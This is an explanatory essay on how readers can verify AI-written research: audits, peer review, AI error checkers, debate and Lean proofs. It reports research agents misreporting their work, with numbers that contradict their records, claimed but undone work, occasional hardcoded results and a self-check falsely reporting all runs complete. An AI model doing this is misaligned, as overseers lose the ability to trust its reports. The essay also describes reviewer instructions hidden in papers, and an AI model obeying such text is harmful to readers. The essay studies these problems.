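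Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 of them the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

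A paper failed if it broke a single rule, so many of these failures are far from fraud. *Beyond fabrication*, which re-examines the same papers, gives examples such as a claim of 400 rounds of training where the logs record 320. One paper credited its new method with a score that belonged to the older method it was compared with. Another reported that its approach multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but the figure in the files was a running time of 1.57 seconds. Papers broke rules against outright cheating, such as typing in a result instead of computing it, about 1% of the time. A reader of the text would not notice any of these faults, whether they came from carelessness or deceit.

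GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers along with everyone else's, so its grades should be treated with caution. *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra had passed six, but both found the papers by OpenAI's agents to be the cleanest. The failure rate therefore depends a lot on the grader, while the ranking of the developers looks more stable, at least in this small sample.

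Other audits also found large differences between agents. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), the rate of mismatch between paper and records was 17.9% for Claude Code and 77% for Kimi Code. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports that an audit of 75 AI-written papers found fictional method sections and scores on the wrong scale.

An agent's own checks can also mislead it. In one of the projects that Lee and colleagues inspected, Claude Fable 5 planned experiments but left four of them out of the schedule. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but based it on the faulty schedule. The check reported "41/41" runs complete, which would have reassured anyone who saw only that line.

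### What peer reviewers made of AI-written papers

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI. With the organisers' permission, the researchers submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 for which the system had produced the ideas, experiments and text. The researchers chose the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit them. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones.

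One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average above the acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two out of three typical papers.

The developers reviewed the three papers themselves and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference. They list the system's common faults as naive ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, errors in experiments, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. Jeff Clune, one of the developers, called the papers "okay but not great" in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

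The company Intology also reported that a paper by its system Zochi had passed review for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. According to Scientific American, people had verified the results before submission and dealt with the reviewers. The Autoscience Institute reported acceptances at ICLR workshops before Sakana's. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-written research with AI reviewers, rejected papers by an earlier version of Jr. AI Scientist for small improvements, modest novelty and too few comparisons.

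These cases involve a few papers that people had selected. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports reviews of unselected output. An AI system wrote 166 machine-learning papers without human help, and 55 volunteers reviewed 140 of them. The reviewers had to check the papers' claims against the code, logs and raw results. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 means acceptable, the average rating was 3.17, and no review gave more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer.

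The reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers, or 28%. The flags were much more common in reviews that gave the lowest rating (43.5%) than in those that gave a 6 (2%). This may be because better papers also have fewer integrity problems, or because reviewers give a low rating when they find an invented result. On average, the reviewers scored presentation higher than soundness or contribution. They were not an independent committee, and two were also developers of the system.

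People who have already worked on the same question may be the toughest reviewers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes "shadow evaluations", in which an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors review what it produces. *Beyond fabrication* reports that in two such trials the agents handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers.

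*ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that 72.1% of its system's papers met an AI reviewer's acceptance standard. But an AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript can mistake an invented ablation study for a strength, as happened with the reviewer that Miyai and colleagues used.

Acceptance means that reviewers found a paper interesting and plausible enough for the venue. For an outsider, it is some evidence that the study was well designed, because a specialist can see from the text whether an experiment of that kind could support the conclusion. It is much weaker evidence that the experiment happened as described, because reviewers usually judge the manuscript and sometimes the code, but rarely a full record of the work. This is also true of papers written by people.

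### A fair comparison with human papers

Bianchi and colleagues found potentially substantive mistakes in 24 to 36% of published machine-learning papers, depending on the venue. Their checker read only the PDF, and 54% of the mistakes it found were in mathematics and formulas. It could not detect that an author had reported the wrong run or trained for 320 rounds instead of 400. Comparing their figure with the 114 failures out of 135 therefore does not show that AI papers are about three times as bad.

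The samples also differ. Bianchi and colleagues used papers that had passed peer review, whereas Lee and colleagues graded everything the agents submitted. The published papers are not purely human work either, since some of the recent authors will have used language models. At NeurIPS, one of the three venues, the average number of flagged mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, but the study does not establish why.

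A fair test would audit human papers by the same rules, with access to their code and logs. None of these studies did that, and many human researchers would probably fail some of the rules. People do make such mistakes. Wiebe found the coding error in Moretti's paper on inventors only by going back to the analysis. *Beyond fabrication* also mentions an automated check of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology, which found at least one inconsistent result in about half of the papers. The evidence supports the claim that many agents misreport their work and that the best ones do so much less often, but it can't show how far either group is from the human rate.

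### Reading with and without the records

Without code or data, even a careful reader cannot confirm that the author did what the paper describes. Assuming the description is accurate, a specialist can say whether the results support the conclusion. An outsider can check whether the numbers agree with each other and consider how often papers from that system or laboratory turn out to be accurate.

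Code, data and logs let a reader test part of the condition, but the reader has to find the particular run that the sentence describes, not just the same number somewhere in the files. In *Beyond fabrication*, a search for matching values accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them were real results from the wrong place. Failing to find the run is only weak evidence that the number is unsupported. A stricter program that checked the context of each number left many unconfirmed, but human annotators could trace 19 of the 31 unconfirmed numbers in a held-out sample to a proper source.

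A report can also match its records and still be wrong, if both contain the same false value. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a test with 74 faulty results. In 49 of them, the report disagreed with the log or the results file, and checking the records caught every one. In the other 25, the researchers had written the same false value into the log, the results and the report, and checking the records caught none. Finding those faults requires recalculating the value from the code and its inputs, or rerunning the code.

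Even a successful rerun of the code would not expose the batch error that Miyai and colleagues found, because the faulty code would produce the same impressive score each time. Someone who knows the field has to read the code. For research done outside a computer, a rerun also can't show whether the measurements are real. If someone made up the weights of 60 mice, correct code would still produce exactly the table in the paper, so the reader has to trust whoever weighed the mice.

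## Asking another AI to check the paper

An outsider with no colleague in the field can ask a second AI about a paper and get an answer within minutes, as Gans did when he asked Gemini about his econometrics paper. He asked whether the paper made sense, which Gemini could answer with a yes or no. He could instead have asked which step was most likely to be wrong, and why.

### Why a named fault is worth more than a verdict

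A non-expert can do little with an AI's verdict on a paper except accept or reject it. If a model reports that a forty-page proof is sound, the reader needs to know how often that model is right about similar proofs, and few readers have that information.

A reader can look into a specific objection from the AI, such as a claim that Lemma 4 fails when n = 2. They can confirm that the paper has a Lemma 4 and that it is meant to cover n = 2. If they can get no further, they can send the objection to the author or a specialist, who may need only minutes to answer it, while refereeing the whole proof could take months.

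An outsider can verify some objections without trusting the AI that raised them. Suppose a paper claims that the inequality in First Proof's coin problem holds for p = 0.4. If an AI checker objects only that the proof is unconvincing, that is no use to an outsider. But it might instead point to three coins of equal weight, whose total reaches 0.4 only about 35% of the time instead of the required 40%. Anyone who remembers school probability can confirm that this disproves the claim.

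A verdict can also be right for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, programming and other subjects, with experts' notes on the errors. It scores a model separately on recognising that a solution is flawed and on finding the error that the experts found. Some of its arguments about computer programs reach the right verdict but misidentify what is wrong with the program. A reader given only the verdict cannot tell such an argument from a good one.

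Models may also spot errors better when asked to look for them. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to spot the errors in 13 papers when asked to review them, but did better when asked specifically for errors.

However, a model asked to find faults can report one that doesn't exist. ChatGPT did this with Karagila's proof, and an outsider could not have dismissed the objection as he did. An outsider therefore needs to know how many real errors a checker finds and how many of its objections are false.

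### How many errors models find

Researchers evaluate an AI checker by its recall, the share of a paper's errors it finds, and its precision, the share of its reported errors that are real. If a paper contains five errors and the checker reports ten, four of which are real, its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%.

recall = real errors found / all real errors = 4/5 = 80%

precision = real errors found / all errors listed = 4/10 = 40%

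Recall matters most to a reader who wants to be sure that nothing is wrong, and precision to one who has to ask a busy specialist about every objection.

The GPT-5 checker that Bianchi and colleagues ran on machine-learning papers did quite well on planted mistakes, with a precision of 83% and a recall of 60%. But most of the mistakes it flagged were minor, and the figures have been lower in tests on serious errors.

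*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., May 2025) introduced SPOT, a test made up of 83 papers from ten fields. The papers contain 91 errors that their own authors had acknowledged and that had led to corrections or retractions. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors (its recall), but only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error (its precision). Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with a recall of 10.1%. The scoring counted every objection that was not on the list as false, which could make precision look too low, but the paper's case studies suggested that the models rarely found genuine errors that others had missed.

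FLAWS (Xi et al., November 2025) used language models to plant errors in papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Each of the 713 errors invalidated one of the paper's main claims. The models under test then listed the passages they judged most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 included the right passage 39.1% of the time when it could list ten, and 19.2% when it could list three. Someone who checked all ten passages each time would read about 26 passages for every planted error found. That might be a good use of an hour for an author, but an outsider would need a specialist's help with many of the 26.

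By June 2026, the results were much better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a paper into sections and gives the hardest ones the most computing time. Separate agents check each section with the whole paper available for context, and another agent combines their reports. In a test on 29 mathematical errors from SPOT, the tool found 26 (89.7%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, found 16 (55.2%) when given a single request.

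One paper in the test was about a type of infinite-dimensional space. The AI accepted a false claim about certain maps when given the single request, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. This counterexample is harder for an outsider to check than the one with three coins, but a specialist could check it without reading the rest of the paper.

The rise from 21.1% to 89.7% exaggerates the progress. Google's researchers used only errors in equations and proofs, and the older model o3 had already found 62.6% of SPOT's errors of that kind when given four attempts. They also marked an answer as correct if it was logically equivalent to the known error, while SPOT's marking was stricter. The test measured only recall, which is the share of known errors that a model finds.

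Surveys of authors give some idea of how common false alarms are. Google offered an earlier version of the tool, built on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, to people submitting papers to two computer science conferences. Of the 733 respondents from ICML, a machine-learning conference, 35.4% reported that it had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. Of the 124 from STOC, a theory conference, 11.6% reported the same. One team wrote that it had found "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". But only 64.8% of the ICML respondents and 55.8% of the STOC respondents considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual, and false claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common complaints.

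More than 90% of both groups still found the feedback helpful. Authors know their paper well and can quickly discard a bad objection. An outsider given the same list lacks that knowledge, so a tool that is very useful to authors could be much less useful to readers.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (*Beyond Imitation*, October 2026) found that how well their AI review system caught errors depended on the type of error. They had a language model plant 1,164 contradictions in 257 machine-learning papers, and ranked each one by how closely it was connected to a main claim. The system, which read each paper in three passes, caught over 70% of the contradictions that concerned a main claim itself, but fewer of those in less central statements.

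The same system did much worse on papers that authors had withdrawn because of real errors. Its reviews matched the authors' stated reason in 16% of cases, and raised a similar problem in 26%. Planted contradictions may be easier to notice than real errors. In a small check, human raters judged that about a third of the planted contradictions did not fit the surrounding sentences. The system was also designed for machine learning, whereas many of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics.

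The gap also fits the difference between coherence and correctness. A fairly ordinary model can compare passages throughout a forty-page paper, so it can help an outsider find contradictions. But many of the withdrawn papers will have failed at a step that doesn't contradict anything else in the text.

Teo and colleagues built their system on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, so their low figures don't show that AI checkers got worse between June and October. They also switched off web search so that the system could not find the authors' withdrawal notes. Google's tool uses web search in its last stage, which may have helped it because the errors it looked for were already public.

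None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which probably find more errors. But strong models can still disagree about the same papers, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did when they graded research agents' work.

### What it means when the checker finds nothing

If a checker misses most errors, a reader learns little when it raises no objection to a paper. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all papers are sound and that a checker raises a serious objection to 20% of the sound ones. The table shows how confident a reader should be that a paper is sound after checking it with a weak checker or a strong one.

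| Unsound papers in which the checker finds a serious fault | Belief that the paper is sound if it finds nothing | Belief if it raises an objection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 40% |
| 90% | 89% | 18% |

A clean report from the weak checker raises the reader's belief from 50% to only 53%, while one from the strong checker raises it to 89%.

These figures assume that the reader learns only whether there was an objection. A reader who also asks a specialist about the objection can judge the paper better. If the specialist confirms that the objection is right and that the conclusion depends on it, the paper no longer supports its conclusion. If the specialist rejects the objection, the reader is in roughly the same position as if there had been none.

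Many AI reviewers list weaknesses for every paper, so a reader learns nothing from the mere fact that they raised an objection. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers reuse the same questions for very different papers. In its test, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in ordinary conference reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. An outsider can safely give less weight to an objection that would fit almost any paper, such as a request for more details.

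### Scores that change with the wording

Some non-experts will ask an AI to score a paper out of ten. Baumann and colleagues tested how much such scores depend on writing style. They took 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and had GPT models rewrite them without adding any experiments. Three AI reviewers, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored both versions. The rewritten papers scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale across all combinations of rewriter, reviewer and instructions.

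Most of the changes were stylistic, but some rewritten papers also contained new interpretations that the results did not support. A paper could therefore become less accurate and still get a higher score. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports a similar effect from superficial rewording of the abstract alone. The effect appeared in several disciplines, for both human-written and AI-written papers, and the AI reviewers also gave higher scores for soundness.

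In July 2026, Science News covered the problem for general readers in Ananya's *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026). Some authors have tried the cruder method of writing instructions to AI reviewers into their papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that such instructions have appeared in published papers. Authors can make this text invisible on the page, so an outsider who uploads a file to an AI may pass on an instruction without knowing it.

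A shift of 0.45 points is small compared with the differences between reviewers. In Baumann and colleagues' test, GPT's scores averaged 7.3, Claude's 6.1, and human reviewers' 4.3. An outsider might be impressed by a paper that got seven out of ten from GPT, although that is slightly below GPT's average.

These experiments measured scores and did not test whether restyling a paper also makes a checker less likely to find a particular false step. A reader who asks the checker for faults and checks each one is at least less exposed to the influence of style, because three coins of equal weight refute the claim about p = 0.4 however well the paper is written.

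### Several checkers with the same blind spot

Asking three models to check a paper seems sensible, since one may miss a fault. If each model misses 30% of faults and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a particular fault is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that one fault in five is invisible to all three. Each checker still misses 30% of faults overall, so it misses these 20% and another 10% that it could have found. That is one in eight of the remaining 80%. The share of faults that all three miss is then

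0.20 + 0.80 × (1/8)³ ≈ 0.202

or about 20%. The table extends the example to other numbers of checkers. The last two columns are for a reader who starts with a 50% belief that the paper is sound and gets a clean report from every checker. To keep the arithmetic simple, they assume that each unsound paper has one fault and that the checkers raise no false alarms.

| Checkers | Faults all miss, if independent | Faults all miss, with a shared blind spot | Belief after clean reports, if independent | Belief after clean reports, with a shared blind spot |
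|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% | 92% | 82% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20% | 97% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20% | over 99.9% | 83% |

If the AI checkers share a blind spot, a second checker helps a little and any more hardly help at all. A reader who feels almost certain that a paper is correct because ten checkers found no errors would be wrong about one paper in six.

Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's work on a physics calculation. He writes that the models caught one another's errors and that agreement among all three was a good sign. GPT also solved the hardest integral, which Claude had got wrong. But Schwartz found a few places where all three had missed terms. Calculations of this kind produce infinite quantities, which physicists remove with a standard convention that also removes certain constants. None of the models seemed able to apply the convention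 correctly, and they could not sort out a leftover log(4π). Schwartz noticed the problem because he knew the convention, whereas an outsider would have seen only that the three models agreed.

Running one model several times has a similar limit. On SPOT, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one attempt and 37.8% in four. If every error had the same 18.4% chance of being found on each attempt, four attempts would have found 56%. The shortfall suggests that o3 was very unlikely to find some of the errors, even with repeated attempts. False alarms also accumulate. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten issues per attempt and has a 10% chance of including a critical error among them. After ten attempts, someone would have to check about 100 issues to find, on average, one critical error.

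Using two models to check a paper works better when they have different weaknesses. In four attempts at SPOT, o3 found most of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and fewer than 5% of the equation and proof errors. An outsider could find more errors by using both models than by running either one eight times, but would have to know in advance which kinds of error each one misses.

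AI reviewers agree with one another about a paper's overall quality much more than they agree with people. Baumann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers and 0.15 between AI and human scores, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect one. This could be because models trained on similar text share the same biases, or because human scores are erratic. There is good evidence that human scores are erratic. An experiment at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, found that different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

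Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI review scores for 8,015 ICLR submissions that had received both kinds of review. If you pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the accepted one has the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score about 71% of the time. The comparison favours the human reviewers because the conference used their scores to decide what to accept, and it does not show which scores better reflect a paper's correctness.

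The way a reader asks can also bias the answer. Schwartz found that Claude tended to stop looking after one error, so he had to keep asking until it found nothing new. But if he pressed it for long enough, it would give the answer he seemed to want. An outsider who tells a model that three others approved the paper, or insists that it must contain a mistake, may simply get agreement. It is better to give each model only the paper and the same neutral question.

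### Verdicts where no answer key exists

SPOT and FLAWS could count errors because someone already knew where the errors were. For questions such as which of two research plans is better, researchers can only compare the AI's choice with experts' preferences.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time.

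With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. Newer models have not clearly done better than Fable 5. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored close to chance.

The test is also easier for people than ordinary judgement, because it leaves out the pairs the researchers were unsure about. Before the discussions, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web, so neither may have given a considered opinion.

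Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI to compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five people judging each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

This does not mean that GPT-5.5 was a better judge of research than the experts. Suppose each expert independently picks the more popular report 70% of the time. Two experts then agree when both pick it or neither does, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A judge that always picked the more popular report would agree with each expert 70% of the time. So a model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by consistently picking the report most experts prefer.

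The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. It also overlaps with the range for Fable 5's result on TASTE, so the two studies may not conflict. Experts agreed more on TASTE largely because the test kept only the clear cases.

Both studies measure which document experts prefer, not whether its claims are true. A model that predicts expert taste could help an outsider decide which of two papers to read. It could not have helped Schwartz see that his factorization formula was wrong, since he had found the formula natural himself.

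### Two models arguing before a lay judge

If only one AI checks a paper, it can mislead a non-expert with no one to contradict it. In a debate, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not check directly.

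Debate could help because an opponent looks for the weakest point in a false claim. Suppose one model defends a forty-page proof and the other attacks Lemma 4. The defender has to answer the objection, the attacker replies, and the dispute narrows to a single statement, which is all the judge has to assess.

Several experiments with human judges have had encouraging results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used people as the debaters. The debaters had read a short story and argued over which of two answers to a question about it was right. The judge had not read the story and saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert who argued for the right answer in half of the cases and the wrong one in the others.

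Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Recchia and colleagues point out that, in experiments of this kind, judges have also become more accurate as the debaters became more capable. This is promising because models are likely to keep improving, even though the outsiders judging them will not become specialists.

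These judges lacked information, though, not expertise. They could understand any passage quoted from the story, so a debater who was right could often win by quoting the relevant sentence. A non-expert reading a technical paper already has the full text but can't tell which sentences are true.

How much this matters depends on the final point in dispute. If a debate about the coin problem comes down to three coins of equal weight, the judge can do the sum and be certain. ChatGPT's failed solution to First Proof's fifth problem would be harder to judge. The attacker would say that the proof needs a cited theorem to hold for every starting shape, but that it holds only for almost every one. The defender might reply that the exceptions are negligible, which is often true in probability theory. To reject that reply, the judge would have to understand why the exceptions matter in this case.

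The questions in these experiments also had two possible answers, one known to be right, whereas a paper may have several faults or none. If it has none, the model assigned to attack it has to argue for a fault that doesn't exist, and the outsider has to recognize, with the defender's help, that the objection is wrong.

Recchia and colleagues discuss whether debate might work less well as problems get harder. Strong models may reach answers by rules of thumb they cannot fully explain, which would reduce the honest side's advantage. If judges did worse on hard questions, it might be because they could not follow good arguments, or because both sides had started using bad ones. The second would be more worrying, because training debaters to win would then reward dishonesty.

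To tell these apart, researchers need problems where experts have already marked the errors, so they can check whether the winning debater named a real one. *FindTheFlaws* provides such problems, but in several of its collections the solutions are only 10 to 13 sentences long. First Proof's solutions are up to 12 pages long and come with referees' reports, so they would make a more realistic test. Outsiders could judge debates about them, and researchers could count how often the judges reached the referees' decision and how often they identified the failed step.

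## Machine-checked proofs, traceable sources and runnable code

A debate helps a lay judge only if it ends at a point the judge can check. An author can make this possible by publishing something with the paper that takes less expertise to check than the paper itself.

Suppose an AI reports that 21 is the largest whole number that divides both 1,071 and 462. A reader who has forgotten how to work this out could still check three equations:

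1,071 = 51 × 21

462 = 22 × 21

7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21

The first two show that 21 divides both numbers. The third shows that no larger number does, because any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide 21. The reader has to multiply, but doesn't need to know how the AI found the 7 and the 3.

### The parts of a formal proof

A formal proof does the same for much harder mathematics. Most mathematicians who write one use Lean, a programming language in which every definition and step has an exact meaning. The author first states the theorem in Lean. The author or an AI then writes a proof that derives this formal statement from definitions and from theorems that Lean has already checked. Many of those theorems come from Mathlib, a large library that human experts maintain.

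Finally, a small program called the kernel goes through the proof and confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. *Lecture 14* of an MIT course (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. An AI may have found the proof by guesswork, but the kernel rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The author can't just write that something follows by a standard argument, because the kernel has to check the argument itself.

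*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, lists a few things the reader must still trust. One is the axioms, the statements that a proof assumes without proving. Lean has three standard axioms, and an author can add others, including false ones. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step, which tells Lean to accept the step for now. A single command prints every axiom a theorem depends on and reveals any "sorry", so someone with no mathematical training can compare the output with the three standard names.

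The kernel could also contain a mistake. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a flaw that could make the kernel accept any statement. Someone had used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and it passed only because of the flaw. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account that they repaired the flaw one hour after it was reported. Other people have written their own checkers, and a proof that passes several of them is unlikely to depend on a flaw in one. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes writing a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit such a flaw without being asked to.

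A proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement matches the claim as worded in the paper. A reader who can't read Lean has to trust that the two match, or ask someone who can.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xᵏ + yᵏ = zᵏ when k is at least 3. Here is a short Lean file that appears to refute it:

```
import Mathlib

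theorem fermat_refuted :
    ¬ (∀ x y z k : ℕ, 2 < k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k) := by
  intro h
  exact h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The part in brackets is the claim that for all x, y, z and k in ℕ, if k is greater than 2, then xᵏ + yᵏ is different from zᵏ. The ¬ in front means "it is not the case that". The proof assumes the claim and applies it to x = y = z = 0 and k = 3. Here 3 is greater than 2, but 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which contradicts the claim.

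Every step in the file is valid, but ℕ in Lean includes zero, and Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers. The file therefore refutes a different statement, which nobody believed. Adding the conditions 0 < x, 0 < y and 0 < z would turn the statement in the brackets into Fermat's theorem.

The faulty statement is adapted from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project, a blog run by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London. According to the post, anyone who knows Lean would notice the mistake. Most outsiders would be suspicious too, because they have heard that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but they would have no such warning with an unfamiliar theorem.

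Some statements are also much longer. Lean's version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom's formalised version of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. When the Xena Project published its post, nobody had claimed to have checked Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

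The post argues that the best evidence for that statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The reason is presumably that if the author had defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list. The statement would then be false, and no proof of it would pass. This reasoning works for a complete list, where most mistakes make the theorem false, but not for a statement with an extra assumption, which makes the theorem easier to prove.

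### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an internal model, on 372 mathematical problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed to have solved 63% of the problems fully, and special cases of another 27%. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, by OpenAI, reports that the average result used roughly as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. No group of referees could read the manuscripts nearly that fast, so it matters how many came with a formal proof.

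Published figures differ. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, gives the lowest.

| Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Xena Project | Manuscripts with some Lean code | about 45% |
| Leech and colleagues | Complete Lean certificates | 42% |
| Quanta Magazine | Results with formal proofs | about a third |

Differences in definition and date could explain the small gap between 42% and 45%. "Some Lean code" is a looser standard than a complete certificate. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release and the Xena Project five weeks after, and OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs in the meantime.

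The figure of a third probably reflects a stricter standard. The Xena Project counts 290 theorems with Lean code and reports that the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252, or 35% of 722. A complete certificate, meaning one whose proof has no gaps, can still prove less than the paper does.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, and Lean's kernel would have rejected the sign error. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of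 Errors*, reports that OpenAI warned in its notes that the results without formal proofs might contain errors.

If 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, three withdrawals amount to less than 1% of those. This isn't a reliable error rate, because it counts only errors that someone has found, and few people have looked. In his 2026 blog post *Disarming the AI Bomb*, the set theorist Asaf Karagila writes that most mathematicians he has talked to are annoyed and in no rush to read the papers, and that some argue about whether anyone needs to decipher them. Karagila has also refused to read the Lean proof for a result in his own field.

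### Code that proves less than the paper

The most common mismatch on record is a Lean proof that proves less than the paper's main claim. For example, one of OpenAI's manuscripts claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The Xena Project calls this corollary an impressive achievement but not the headline result. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the full conjecture. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the code for another manuscript, on the homotopy hypothesis, has the same limitation.

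The same question came up in December 2026, when OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spaces that can be stretched into a sphere but differ from it in the finer structure that calculus requires. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove a famous conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many exist.

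An outsider can guard against this kind of mismatch by asking the author which numbered result in the paper the code proves. The author should be able to answer in a sentence.

Some mismatches are harder to see. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website audited the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six checkers accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The writers had no apparent reason to mislead anyone, and no checker tests for this kind of error.

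One dispute is over whether a formal statement means what its authors say it means. In August 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that two groups with two special properties are the same if a certain algebra built from each is the same. OpenAI's model constructed two different groups with the same algebra, and Lean accepted 37,000 lines of proof. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026) reports that J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas replied the next day that one of the groups lacks both properties. Nielsen also wrote his objections in Lean, and they compile.

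If Lean is sound, the two sets of code cannot both mean what their authors say. Nielsen suggested three explanations, including that OpenAI's code defines one of the properties wrongly, but he didn't establish which was right. His objection would be much stronger if he could point to a faulty definition. No specialist seems to have settled the matter publicly. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* takes responsibility for the correctness of the proof.

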